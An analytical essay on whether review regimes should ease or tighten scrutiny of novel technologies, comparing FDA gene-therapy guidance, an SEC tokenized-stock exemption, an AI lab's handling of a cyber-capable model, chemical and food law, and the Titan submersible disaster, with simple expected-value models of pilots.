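# Novelty as an Exemption from Scrutiny in Technology Oversight

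## What review regimes do when they cannot evaluate something

A review regime is a set of rules that requires someone to examine a technology before or while people use it. Drug agencies assess medicines, securities regulators assess trading venues, and AI companies now assess their own most powerful models. Review works best when the examiner has a test whose results everyone accepts, but new technologies often arrive before anyone has devised one. Some regimes then review the new technology less than they would a familiar one, by approving it on incomplete evidence, postponing the rules, or letting it run as a trial. Many others are stricter with new technologies. This raises the questions of why newness sometimes reduces scrutiny and when it should.

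### Three reviewers without an accepted test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally judges a medicine by a randomized controlled trial. A gene-editing therapy built for one person's mutation cannot be tested this way because there may be only a handful of patients. In February 2026 the agency proposed a substitute in a nonbinding draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). The developer would identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality, connect it to the disease, and target that cause, according to the professional association AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). Instead of using a control group, the FDA could look at how the disease usually progresses in untreated patients. In October the agency issued a second nonbinding draft, *Individualized Human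 Genome Editing Products* (2026), on licence applications and what happens after approval.

American rules for stock exchanges assume an order book, where buyers and sellers post competing bids and offers. An automated market maker is a program that instead holds a pool of assets and computes a price from the amounts in the pool. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *SEC Issues Innovation Exemption for On-Chain Trading of Tokenized NMS Stocks* (2026) that requirements about displayed quotes are hard to apply to such a program without rebuilding it. Some venues use these programs to trade tokenized stocks, which are exchange-listed shares in the form of blockchain tokens. On 17 September 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave those venues a five-year exemption from the legal definition of an exchange.

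An AI company's safety committee reviews frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. It follows a safety framework, the company's published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what it does about them. The committee relies mainly on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to judge whether the model could cause a given harm. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached "Critical", a level of cybersecurity ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (ANI, 2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and tightened security. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it also paused some work and slowed the model down. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*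 confirmed that the model had reached Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The FDA, the SEC and OpenAI each lacked something different. The FDA has an excellent test but cannot run it on five patients. The SEC has plenty of requirements, but they were written for another kind of machine. OpenAI ran the tests it had, but for more than three weeks the results did not decide the matter.

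### Where the procedure stalls

Review usually has five parts. The developer submits a file, and the regime's standard of proof sets how convincing it must be. A test connects the two by turning the question "is it safe enough?" into something measurable. The reviewer then makes a decision and monitors the product in use afterward.

The review procedure works well for ordinary medicines. European, American and Japanese authorities agreed on a common guideline, published by the European Medicines Agency as *Population Exposure* (1995), for drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening. Under it, about 1,500 people should be treated in total, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. An assessor can count the patients and see which serious events were recorded. The guideline also lists reasons to seek more data, such as a benefit that is small or is shown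 only by a surrogate endpoint (a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for the outcome patients care about). A small patient population is a reason to accept less data.

When no test exists for a product, the developer can still submit a file and the law still requires convincing proof, but the assessor cannot tell whether the file meets that requirement. Waiting does not avoid the decision, because the product is either on the market or off it while the assessor waits. A regime's default is what it does when the evidence does not settle the question, and it matters most for products that nobody knows how to test.

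### Four defaults and the burden of proof

Each default puts the burden of proof either on the developer, who must show that the product is safe, or on the regulator, who must show that it is harmful. If no evidence turns up, the side with the burden loses.

A regime can refuse to approve a product until evidence exists. The developer then bears the whole burden of producing that evidence, and the product stays off the market without it. People who would have benefited from the product lose out, and they are hard to count.

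A regime can also admit the product provisionally and require the rest of the evidence later. The 1995 drug guideline contains both defaults. In all three regions, developers could usually file with six months of patient data. The United States and Japan required the twelve-month data before approval, while Europe accepted them afterward. Japan also accepted as few as 500 patients, because its rules required surveillance once the drug was on sale. Provisional approval formally leaves the burden on the developer, but in practice it shifts part of that burden to the regulator. A developer waiting for approval loses money each month that the data are missing, while a developer already selling does not, and if the data never come, the regulator has to act to get the product off the market.

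A third default is to let the product enter the market for a limited time without passing review. Grace periods work this way, and so do some regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a firm may be excused from some rules. The SEC's order also takes this approach, with conditions. A venue must give public notice before it opens, publish its trades, keep records for the SEC, stay within trading limits and offer no credit, and the laws against fraud still apply. But it does not register as an exchange, so nobody has to prove before it opens that the new mechanism serves investors as well as the old one. WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, presented the order as a bridge to permanent rules, and that Commissioner Hester Peirce presented it as a chance to observe. It is then up to the SEC to learn how the mechanism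 performs within five years. If it has neither extended the relief nor written new rules by then, the old rules apply to the venues.

The last default is to leave the thing out of scope. The regulator then carries the whole burden, which goes beyond evidence because someone must first change the law. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, gives the example of distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies. Before 2017, authorities around the world thought their financial uses too immature to regulate. A wave of public token sales changed that view, and the European Union adopted its crypto-asset regulation in 2023, after the trading platform FTX had collapsed. Ahern counts passive "wait and see" as a form of under-regulation. FTX supports that only in part, because its founder was convicted of fraud and money laundering, which were already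 crimes, although nobody had been responsible for looking inside the firm.

People who disagree about a new technology often disagree about how regulators should treat it by default. In *SEC RFI on Exchanges, ATSs, and Tokenized Securities*, SIFMA wanted the SEC to start by assuming that existing market rules apply in full to tokenized securities, whatever the technology. SIFMA is a trade association of established securities firms that already pay to comply with those rules, so it has an interest in newcomers paying too, though that does not make its argument wrong. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends scheduled reviews as the default, with updates as information comes in. A review schedule sets when the regulator looks again but leaves open whether the product can be sold in the meantime, which is what people dispute.

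Frontier model developers mostly choose their own default for cases they cannot evaluate, and they can also decide when they have met the burden of proof they set. OpenAI treated an inconclusive result as a reason for more caution, which puts the burden on those in the company who want to go ahead. Another developer promised to have a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations in place by the time it deployed models beyond the current frontier in coding. This makes refusal the default, but the tests had yet to be written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the promise, gave that developer's framework 0% for evidence that its assurance processes were sufficient.

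### No evidence of harm and evidence of no harm

Supporters of a new product often point out that nobody has yet come to harm from it. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases there have been and whether anyone was looking for harm. If a treatment seriously injures one patient in 100, a doctor who treats 20 patients has about an 82% chance of seeing no injuries. With 300 patients, that chance falls to about 5%.

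Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three. Suppose each case independently carries a probability p of the harm. The probability that n cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a clean record leaves plausible, set that probability at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula for n above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. The rule came from *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

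A hundred cases without harm are consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, the same bound that the 1995 drug guideline gives for its 100 patients treated for a year. With the full 1,500 patients, the bound falls to 0.2%. If a million people then took the drug, 2,000 of them could suffer the harm without contradicting a trial that recorded no cases. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases, twice as many as the guideline expects. Its drafters acknowledged that they did not expect trials to characterise events rarer than one in 1,000.

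If only five patients have been treated and none was injured, the upper bound on the injury rate is about 45%. With one patient, it is 95%. (The shortcut fails for such small numbers, so these figures come from the full equation.) An injury-free record therefore provides almost no information about the safety of a therapy made for one person, which is why the FDA's draft relies so heavily on biological mechanism.

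The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, that they resemble future use, and that someone would have noticed any harm. A product can have thousands of users and still provide almost no evidence if nobody records what happens to them, so the reporting conditions attached to any exemption matter. The other two assumptions are doubtful in AI evaluations. If a model fails 100 times to break into a test network, a bound of 3% would be falsely precise, because the attempts are not independent and one better tool or prompt might turn most of the failures into successes. The words "with the right tools and access" in OpenAI's description of Critical point to this problem.

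### Newness, uncertainty, low risk and urgency

Lighter review of a new product is not always lighter review *because* it is new. Three other grounds often travel with newness.

Uncertainty is the range of outcomes the evidence leaves open. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* lists limited initial information as a typical feature of emerging technologies, along with rapid change, possible extreme outcomes, and people's reactions to the rules. But novelty and uncertainty don't always occur together. A drug that has been on sale for decades can have a rare side effect that no one has measured. A tokenized share is new, yet under the SEC's order it must give its holder the same voting, dividend and liquidation rights as the ordinary share, so most of the uncertainty is about the trading mechanism rather than the asset.

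A risk is low when the expected harm is small, either because the technology can do little damage or because few people are exposed to it. Regulators can sometimes make a risk low by limiting exposure. The SEC capped both the number of stocks a venue may offer and the volume of trading in each, and such caps would limit losses from an old technology just as well. A risk of unknown size is not necessarily low, though the two can look alike in a file with no reported harms.

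Regimes make allowances for urgency because waiting would seriously harm someone. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes in *FDA Publishes Long-Awaited Draft Guidance on "Plausible Mechanism Framework"* (2026) that the FDA's draft on individualized therapies concerns severely debilitating or life-threatening conditions, and that its concepts extend beyond gene editing to other types of individualized therapy. The burden of proof stays with developers, since the FDA is creating no new approval pathway and they must still meet the existing legal standards, as another firm, McDermott, points out in *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. The agency is proposing to accept a different kind of evidence because the patients are desperately ill and too few for a trial.

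One way to tell these grounds apart is to ask whether an old product in the same position would get the same treatment. Under the FDA's draft, an older kind of therapy tailored to one dying patient with a well-understood mutation plausibly would, so need and rarity are the grounds there. By contrast, a venue that wanted to trade the same tokenized shares through an ordinary order book could not use the SEC's exemption, however small the venue or strong its customers' demand.

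## Who decides whether a product is new, and when newness means stricter review

The SEC's exemption favours a new way of trading over an old one. Many review regimes do the reverse and examine a new product more closely than an old one that may be just as dangerous. Under these regimes, the firm that wants to sell a product is usually the first to decide whether it is new.

### A comparison, a list and a date

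US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration with the FDA and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type. Class III devices require premarket approval, for which the maker must show that its particular device is safe and effective. A new type of device goes into Class III automatically, even if it poses little risk, as the lawyer Tyler explains in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on De Novo Process*.

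Most makers avoid premarket approval by arguing that their device is not a new type. They name a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, and claim that theirs is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ, as long as the difference raises no new kind of safety question and the data show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees, the device can go on sale.

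A device with no predicate had no such way out until 1997, when Congress created the De Novo request, which lets a maker ask the FDA to put a novel device of low to moderate risk into Class I or II. According to the FDA's *De Novo request under 21 U.S.C. 513(f)(2)(i)*, Congress wanted to spare the agency and the industry the cost of full approval where simpler controls would do. At first, a maker could make the request only after the FDA had rejected its claim that the device was equivalent to an existing one. Since 2012, makers have been able to apply directly, according to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation (De Novo) Summaries*. If the FDA declines the request, the maker needs premarket approval or a separate reclassification. A new device therefore faces strict review by default, but can avoid it if its risk is low enough.

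Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed about 62,000 chemicals already in commerce, and any chemical not on the list counted as new. A manufacturer had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first. If the agency took no action in that time, the manufacturer could start production. Chemicals on the list stayed on the market unless the EPA could show an unreasonable risk and chose the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban because the EPA had not met this standard.

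In her introduction to a symposium that grew out of a 1988 conference, the legal scholar Mary Lyndon wrote that some chemicals in use were clearly contributing to cancer, but that nobody had enough information about most chemicals to tell which were harmful. Congress amended the law in 2016. The EPA must now reach a safety finding on each new chemical before production starts and review existing ones in order of priority.

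Under European food law, a food is novel if people in the EU did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997 and it belongs to one of the categories in the novel-food regulation, such as insects or foods made by a new process. Nobody may sell a novel food until the European Commission has authorised it. Chia seeds needed this authorisation although people in Central America had eaten them for centuries. The current regulation, which has applied since 2018, offers a quicker procedure for foods with at least 25 years of safe use outside the EU. A food that Europeans were already eating widely in 1996 needs no authorisation under these rules, even if nobody ever tested it.

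### Choosing what to resemble

A chemical manufacturer has little influence over whether its substance is on the inventory. A food company has more, because it must work out for itself whether its product is novel and can look for evidence that people ate the food before 1997. A device maker has the most, because it chooses the predicate and writes the statement of intended use.

Makers mostly have an incentive to claim that a device is familiar. The first maker of a new type pays for the De Novo review, and later makers can then use that device as their predicate and take the cheaper route, as the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) explains. The one advantage of going first is that an applicant aiming for Class II writes the first draft of rules that its competitors will have to follow, because it must propose the special controls. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe)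 shows this requirement in its flow chart *De Novo Request Review Process*. But the FDA also checks for existing predicates, so a maker cannot claim that its device is new just to gain that advantage.

The anthropologist Steve Rayner described a related habit in 2004, which he called the novelty trap. Promoters of a technology stress how new it is when they seek money and how familiar it is when someone asks about the risks. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) applies the idea to AI, where funders expect quick results and developers have reason to exaggerate their inventiveness and play down doubts about safety. Its examples include Baidu, which cheated on an image-recognition benchmark, and Amazon, which misrepresented how police could use its facial recognition software. Both examples show the overselling Rayner described, but neither shows a company telling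 a regulator that the same product was nothing new.

A device maker can honestly call its product a breakthrough in a pitch to investors and substantially equivalent to an existing device in its FDA filing. For example, a glucose meter that sends readings to a phone might transform the market without raising a new kind of safety question. The two claims conflict when the feature that attracts investors is also the one whose risks nobody has tested. A reviewer could check for this by comparing the pitch with the filing.

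### Huber's case against screening the new

Peter Huber, an American lawyer and engineer, argued in 1983 that regulators had their priorities backwards, and that federal health and safety regulation obstructed innovation and often worsened the hazards it was meant to reduce. He made the argument in a law review article, "The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation", and in a shorter companion piece for the magazine *Regulation*, "Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers". In his terms, exorcists try to drive out old risks, such as those of cars and coal mines, while gatekeepers try to keep out new ones, such as those of nuclear power and artificial food additives.

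The two kinds of regulator work under different burdens of proof. The Manhattan Institute's *Who Will Protect Us from Our Protectors?* compares benzene, an old industrial chemical, with a new bioengineered pesticide. The regulator must prove a significant risk before restricting workers' exposure to benzene, whereas the company must prove that the pesticide is safe before selling it. When too little is known to prove either, the old chemical stays in use and the new one stays off the market. Less is likely to be known about more innovative products. Huber added in *The Bhopalization of American Tort Law* that new technologies are on average safer than the ones they displace. If so, delaying their approval keeps people exposed to the greater danger.

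Politics reinforces the pattern, because the people who lose their jobs when an old factory closes will object. A stricter standard for a factory that has not been built yet upsets far fewer people.

One reply is that new products may be safer on average *because* regulators screen them. If screening stops the worst candidates, the products that reach the market will look safe, but their record does not show how safe new products would be without it. An average can also hide a rare product that does enormous or irreversible damage. And it is usually cheaper to fix a design before factories and customers depend on it, which is a reason to demand more of new products even when the hazard is the same.

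Huber identified a real gap between the treatment of old and new risks, but regulators can also close it by examining old products more closely. In 2016, for example, Congress required the EPA to evaluate chemicals already in use. The argument for easing review of new products is strongest when a new product would replace something known to be worse, such as a pesticide that poisons farm workers. It is weak when the existing technology has a good safety record, as deep-diving submersibles did when the American company OceanGate built one out of carbon fibre.

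### The Titan submersible

Submersibles that dive to the depth of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres, usually carry their passengers in a steel or titanium sphere, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. OceanGate's Titan instead had a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. Ship owners normally have a vessel "classed", meaning a private classification society checks its design, construction and upkeep against published standards. OceanGate did not have Titan classed, and explained why in *Why Isn't Titan Classed?*, published on 21 February 2019.

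OceanGate said that innovation by definition lies outside an accepted system. It conceded that classification societies were willing to look at new designs, but said that without existing standards their approval often took several years. It called educating outsiders about each innovation before real-world testing "anathema to rapid innovation". It also argued that most accidents at sea come from operator error, and that classing does not address this. It said that sensors on the hull would detect damage early enough for the crew to surface safely on every dive, whereas classing required proof of a submersible's depth rating only every three years. It described a plan for a surveyor to witness a test dive as an interim step towards classification.

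The point about operator error has the same weakness as Huber's average. Most large operators require classed vessels, so mechanical failures may be rare partly because classification societies catch bad designs. The company acknowledged in its statement that classing might filter out unsatisfactory builders.

William Kohnen had already written to OceanGate in 2018 to object on behalf of dozens of people in the industry. He said in ON&T's *TAKE 5* interview that Titan was the only one of ten submersibles able to reach the *Titanic* that had no class certificate. Patrick Lahey told Congress that certification had helped his engineers rather than held them back, though he has a commercial interest because his company, Triton, sells certified submersibles. In late 2018 Triton delivered a craft that can reach the deepest point in the ocean, and in 2019 a surveyor from the classification society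 DNV joined a certification dive to 10,932 metres. The craft's approval shows that a society could certify an ambitious new design within the period when OceanGate was calling the process too slow. But the craft kept the usual titanium sphere, so its approval does not show how quickly DNV could have assessed a carbon-fibre hull.

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way down to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people on board, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) found that the main cause was the company's failure to follow established engineering protocols. Titan was on its second hull, as the first had been damaged and went out of service in 2019. Before OceanGate took passengers to the *Titanic* in the new hull, it made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres. It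 numbered the fatal dive 88, but that count included 49 dives made with the first hull.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Titan submersible operated without oversight* (2026) reported that OceanGate never tested whether the finished hull matched the strength assumed in its design. Damage built up on each dive until the hull failed. The strain readings changed markedly after a dive in July 2022, but according to the Coast Guard's investigators, the company plotted strain against time instead of depth and missed the shift. To guard against failure of the new hull, OceanGate also relied on another innovation, a separate acoustic system meant to tell the crew when to surface. The Canadian board's full *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that nobody had shown this system could consistently give enough warning.

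Newness was OceanGate's reason for skipping a private certificate, but it gave the company no legal exemption. Under US rules, a submersible with even one paying passenger needs a Coast Guard certificate of inspection. But local Coast Guard officers could designate a submersible as an oceanographic research vessel, which freed it from most of those rules. OceanGate had used this category for earlier craft and called its customers "mission specialists". Some paid $45,000 to dive in the Hudson Canyon, and participants told investigators that they were paying for a ride. The company sought neither the certificate nor the research designation for Titan. In 2017, an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that the planned *Titanic* dives would be illegal. The employee testified that Rush replied he would register Titan in the Bahamas and operate in international waters. OceanGate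 dropped the registration because the Bahamas required classing.

The rules still gave innovators little help. The United States had no design standards specific to submersibles, its main guidance dated from 1993, and Coast Guard inspectors lacked expertise. The Coast Guard also limited the passenger submersibles it inspected to a depth of 150 feet (about 46 metres). Industry leaders told the investigators that such limits discouraged new passenger services and might have encouraged operators like OceanGate to ignore the rules. The investigators concluded that the weak regulations had likely contributed to Rush's decision to work entirely outside them, though he had also told CBS in 2021 that he had "broken some rules" to build Titan.

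The board recommended a clear process for certifying novel submersibles and a team of experts to help local inspectors. It also wanted to end the research designation for submersibles and make class standards compulsory for American submersibles that carry anyone besides the owner. Together, these changes would apply strict rules by default but give novel designs a route to approval, much as De Novo does for medical devices. In Canada, where officials knew that Titan was operating but never inspected it, the transport department issued a bulletin on passenger submersibles in April 2026. The Canadian board said such bulletins are unenforceable and called for binding rules.

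### What predicts stricter review

Four factors might explain why some regimes are stricter with new products and others are more lenient. The law may prohibit sales without permission, or allow them by default. Established firms may organise to keep rivals out. Visible harm may have prompted the rules. Users may have no alternative to the new product, which makes delay harmful. The table applies these factors to the regimes above and to two from the previous section.

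| Regime | Default for a new product | Law starts from | Organised incumbents | Earlier visible harm | Alternatives for users | Effect of newness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Class III, unless the FDA grants a De Novo request | Prohibition | Yes | Yes, from devices on sale | Often | Stricter |
| US chemicals, 1976–2016 | Production after 90 days unless the EPA acts | Permission | Yes | Yes, from chemicals in use | Usually | Somewhat stricter |
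| US chemicals since 2016 | No production before an EPA finding | Prohibition | Yes | Yes, from chemicals in use | Usually | Stricter |
| EU novel foods | No sale before authorisation | Prohibition | Yes | Little from novel foods | Plenty | Stricter |
| US passenger submersibles | No paying passengers without a certificate | Prohibition | Few firms | Little before 2023 | Yes | Stricter on paper; Titan had no review |
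| Tokenized-stock venues | Five-year exemption with conditions | Prohibition | Yes, and they objected | Yes, in crypto markets | Ordinary exchanges | Lighter |
| Individualized gene therapies (FDA draft) | Approval on evidence about mechanism | Prohibition | Few | Some, in early trials | Usually none | Different evidence |

Whether the law prohibits or permits products by default does not predict whether new ones will face stricter review. Laws that prohibit by default can treat new products strictly or leniently, and American chemicals law was stricter on new substances than on old ones both before and after its default changed in 2016. Where the default is prohibition, however, lenient treatment requires a deliberate decision, such as the SEC's.

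The influence of incumbents explains somewhat more about when newness means stricter review. King's College London's *Regulation and Innovation* argues that well-organised established firms can capture regulation and survive delays that would ruin a start-up. This fits the protection American law gave to chemicals already on sale. But established securities firms opposed special treatment for tokenized stocks, and the SEC granted the exemption anyway.

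Visible harm helps explain when legislators act. Congress passed the 1976 device law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, had injured many women. The law put new types of device in the strictest class by default, although the injuries had come from a product already on the market. Submersibles, by contrast, had a good safety record, which gave officials little reason to update the rules until five people died.

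A lack of alternatives best explains why some regimes review new products less strictly. A patient with a unique mutation may have no other treatment, while Europeans waiting for a novel food can eat other foods. But seven hand-picked regimes cannot establish a general rule, and the treatment of tokenized shares plainly contradicts this explanation, since an investor who cannot buy one can buy the ordinary share instead.

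## The reasons for lighter review of new technologies, and when they hold

The SEC's exemption for tokenized shares must therefore be justified by something other than need. Commissioner Peirce defends it as a chance to observe, which assumes that regulators can learn some things only by letting people use a product. Supporters of lighter review often also argue that delay causes deaths and financial losses, that old rules fit new products badly, that agencies lack the staff or legal power to review them, and that a country that insists on strict review loses business to one that does not. Whether each argument holds depends on the product and the regulator.

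### Harms that appear only in use

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is young, a government could change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives two examples. Electric and petrol cars competed at the start of the twentieth century, and petrol won. Drivers have only recently begun to switch to electric cars in large numbers, although researchers had known for decades that petrol cars pollute more. Nuclear engineers could have built power stations around heavy-water reactors, which at first had lower running costs and were probably safer. But the US Navy developed light-water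 reactors for its submarines, and private companies followed.

The first half of the dilemma supports early admission. If a harm shows up only in use, a regulator who forbids use will know no more about it in five years than today. This argument assumes that no test before sale would find the harm, that someone will notice it afterward, and that the regulator can then take the product away. The second half of the dilemma casts doubt on the last assumption. Collingridge advised governments to prefer technologies that stay easy to correct, rather than simply wait and see.

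The assumption about testing is often false too. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that a new technology can do harm in a familiar way: "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Chemists can measure the gases a new engine emits before anyone buys one. Similarly, OceanGate did not need to carry passengers to test whether a carbon-fibre hull weakens under repeated pressure.

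By Parson's account, regulators have struggled more when no one knew how a product could do harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators, seemed harmless through decades of use. In 1974, two chemists worked out that the gases could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, and others then looked for damage because of their prediction.

Deploying a technology reveals the most about its harms when they depend on how people respond to it. Nobody could have measured in a laboratory how smartphones would affect driving. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. That seems right for those three, but not for every danger from AI. OpenAI, for example, learned from evaluations that Astra could attack well-protected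 systems.

### Delay, bad fit, weak agencies and rival countries

Delaying a new technology can also harm people. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) cites an average of twelve years between a drug's first pre-clinical tests and FDA approval. Someone who dies in the eleventh of those years, from a disease the drug would have cured, matters as much as someone killed by a bad drug. But this argument assumes that the drug works, which is what the tests are meant to find out. If the evidence so far suggests that a product's expected harms outweigh its expected benefits, approving it early will on average cause more deaths than it prevents, unless the regulator learns something from early use.

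Old rules can also fit new technologies badly. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) cites a 2017 finding by the consultancy Deloitte that US authorities had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. A rule that nobody has revised may still work well, so these figures show neglect more than failure. But some rules do fit badly, as the SEC's requirements about displayed quotes do for automated market makers. A bad fit justifies replacing the requirement but not giving up its purpose, so regulators can ask what it was for. If displayed quotes help customers check that they are getting a fair price, a program that computes prices could publish those prices in some other form.

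Some agencies lack the expertise to review a new technology properly. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites a 2025 finding by the US Government Accountability Office of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise". An examiner who does not understand an application will probably either delay it or approve it without proper scrutiny, and neither protects people very well. But lighter review at the start requires more staff later, and an agency that cannot examine a product before sale is unlikely to be able to detect its harms among millions of users and then win a court case to remove it. An agency's lack of expertise is also a reason to leave the burden of proof with developers, who employ the experts.

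Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress raised the competition argument in 2024, when they urged California's governor to reject SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes their letter, part of which concerned American competitiveness. The governor vetoed the bill. Competition is a good reason for leniency when refusal would not keep the harm out. If a company will build the same model elsewhere and criminals everywhere can then use it, the strict jurisdiction still suffers the harm and also loses the jobs. The argument is much weaker for a drug, because its side effects fall on the patients who take it and a country can protect its own patients by refusing to approve it. If every country relaxes its rules to keep up with the others, none gains an advantage and all bear more risk.

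A threat to leave can also be empty if the other country is just as strict, as OceanGate found in the Bahamas.

### Leniency without a good reason

Some accounts of lenient review explain why it happens without justifying it. According to Parson, the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate, and concentrated among particular people or firms, while the harms are delayed and spread over many. A company that stands to earn a billion dollars from an exemption is therefore more likely to hire lobbyists than a million people who each face a small risk. The exemption may still be justified, but successful lobbying is not evidence that it is.

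Similar pressure affects how officials read uncertain evidence. Parson recounts a 1993 argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can safely take, and political pressure pushes officials to settle each doubt in favour of a larger catch.

People also treat "nobody has shown that this is harmful" as if it meant "this is safe". Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before breaking up on its tenth launch in 1986. By the calculation for small trials in the first section, nine flights without a disaster are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

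Officials can also have reasons to be too cautious. Malladi (2020), in *Judged in Hindsight*, models a regulator whom others judge after learning the outcome. This regulator limits or delays approval even when no new information is coming. So critics of slow agencies sometimes have a point, whether or not the product is new.

### A product in two periods

A small model shows how much the learning argument depends on what happens after admission. Suppose a product can be on the market for two periods and is harmful with probability p. In each period, a safe product yields a benefit b and a harmful one causes harm h. After the first period, the regulator detects a harmful product with probability q and removes a detected product with probability w. Refusing the product at the outset has a value of zero.

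A safe product brings 2b. A harmful one always does damage in the first period. It does the same damage in the second unless the regulator both detects and removes it, which happens with probability qw. The expected cost of a harmful product is therefore h + h(1 − qw), or h(2 − qw), and full admission is worth

2b(1 − p) − ph(2 − qw)

If b = 10, h = 60 and p = 0.2, the product's expected value in a single period is 10 × 0.8 − 60 × 0.2 = −4, so a regulator who could learn nothing would refuse it. Over two periods, admitting it can be worthwhile, because the regulator may be able to keep the product if it is safe and drop it if it is not.

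| Policy | After the first period | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing changes | 0 |
| Admit fully | Regulator always detects and removes a harmful product (qw = 1) | +4 |
| Admit fully | qw = 2/3 | 0 |
| Admit fully | qw = 0.5 | −2 |
| Admit fully | Regulator never removes it (qw = 0) | −8 |
| Pilot on 10% of users | Reveals the truth; regulator ends it if harmful and expands it if safe | +7.6 |
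| Pilot on 10% of users | Reveals nothing; regulator ends it | −0.4 |
| Pilot on 10% of users | Reveals nothing; product expands anyway | −4.4 |

Full admission is worthwhile only if qw, the probability that the regulator both detects a harmful product and removes it, is above two-thirds. This is hard to achieve because the two probabilities multiply. A regulator who detects 80% of harmful products and removes 80% of those stops only 64% of all harmful products, which makes the value of full admission slightly negative.

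A pilot with a tenth of the users cuts the expected loss in the first period from 4 to 0.4. If the pilot shows whether the product is safe and the regulator can end the pilot, everyone gets the product in the second period only if it is safe. This adds an expected gain of 10 × 0.8 = 8, for a total of 7.6. If the pilot reveals nothing and the product expands anyway, the second period adds a further expected loss of 4.

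Most pilots would fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that if a product is harmful, the pilot has a one-third chance of revealing it, and the regulator would then end the product. Expanding the product when the pilot finds nothing is then worth 8 − 12 × 2/3 = 0. A pilot with a lower chance of revealing harm gives no reason to expand the product, even if the pilot seems to have gone well.

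A small pilot may cost little and still fail this condition, because it can include too few people to reveal a rare, severe harm. Suppose a market has 10,000 people and a severe harm strikes one user in 2,000. Even if users report every case, a pilot with 1,000 people has only a 39% chance of revealing one, compared with 99% for full admission. If the regulator removes every product it finds to be harmful, the pilot is worth 0.3 and full admission 3.9.

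These results depend entirely on measurement and reversal. Without them, full admission only doubles the loss from a single period. An official who proposes to learn from use should therefore be able to say what the agency will measure, who will report it, and what legal power the agency would use to withdraw the product.

The model assumes that there will be a second period in which to correct a mistake. If the first use of a product, on any scale, has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe with a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 10, which lowers even the perfect pilot's 7.6 to −2.4. The model also assumes that a pilot on a tenth of the users does a tenth of the harm. This is roughly true of a pill, but not of a modified microbe that can spread or an AI system that one customer can use against thousands of strangers. A single total does not show that those strangers get no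 benefit from the product and never agreed to the trial.

### What economists assume about learning

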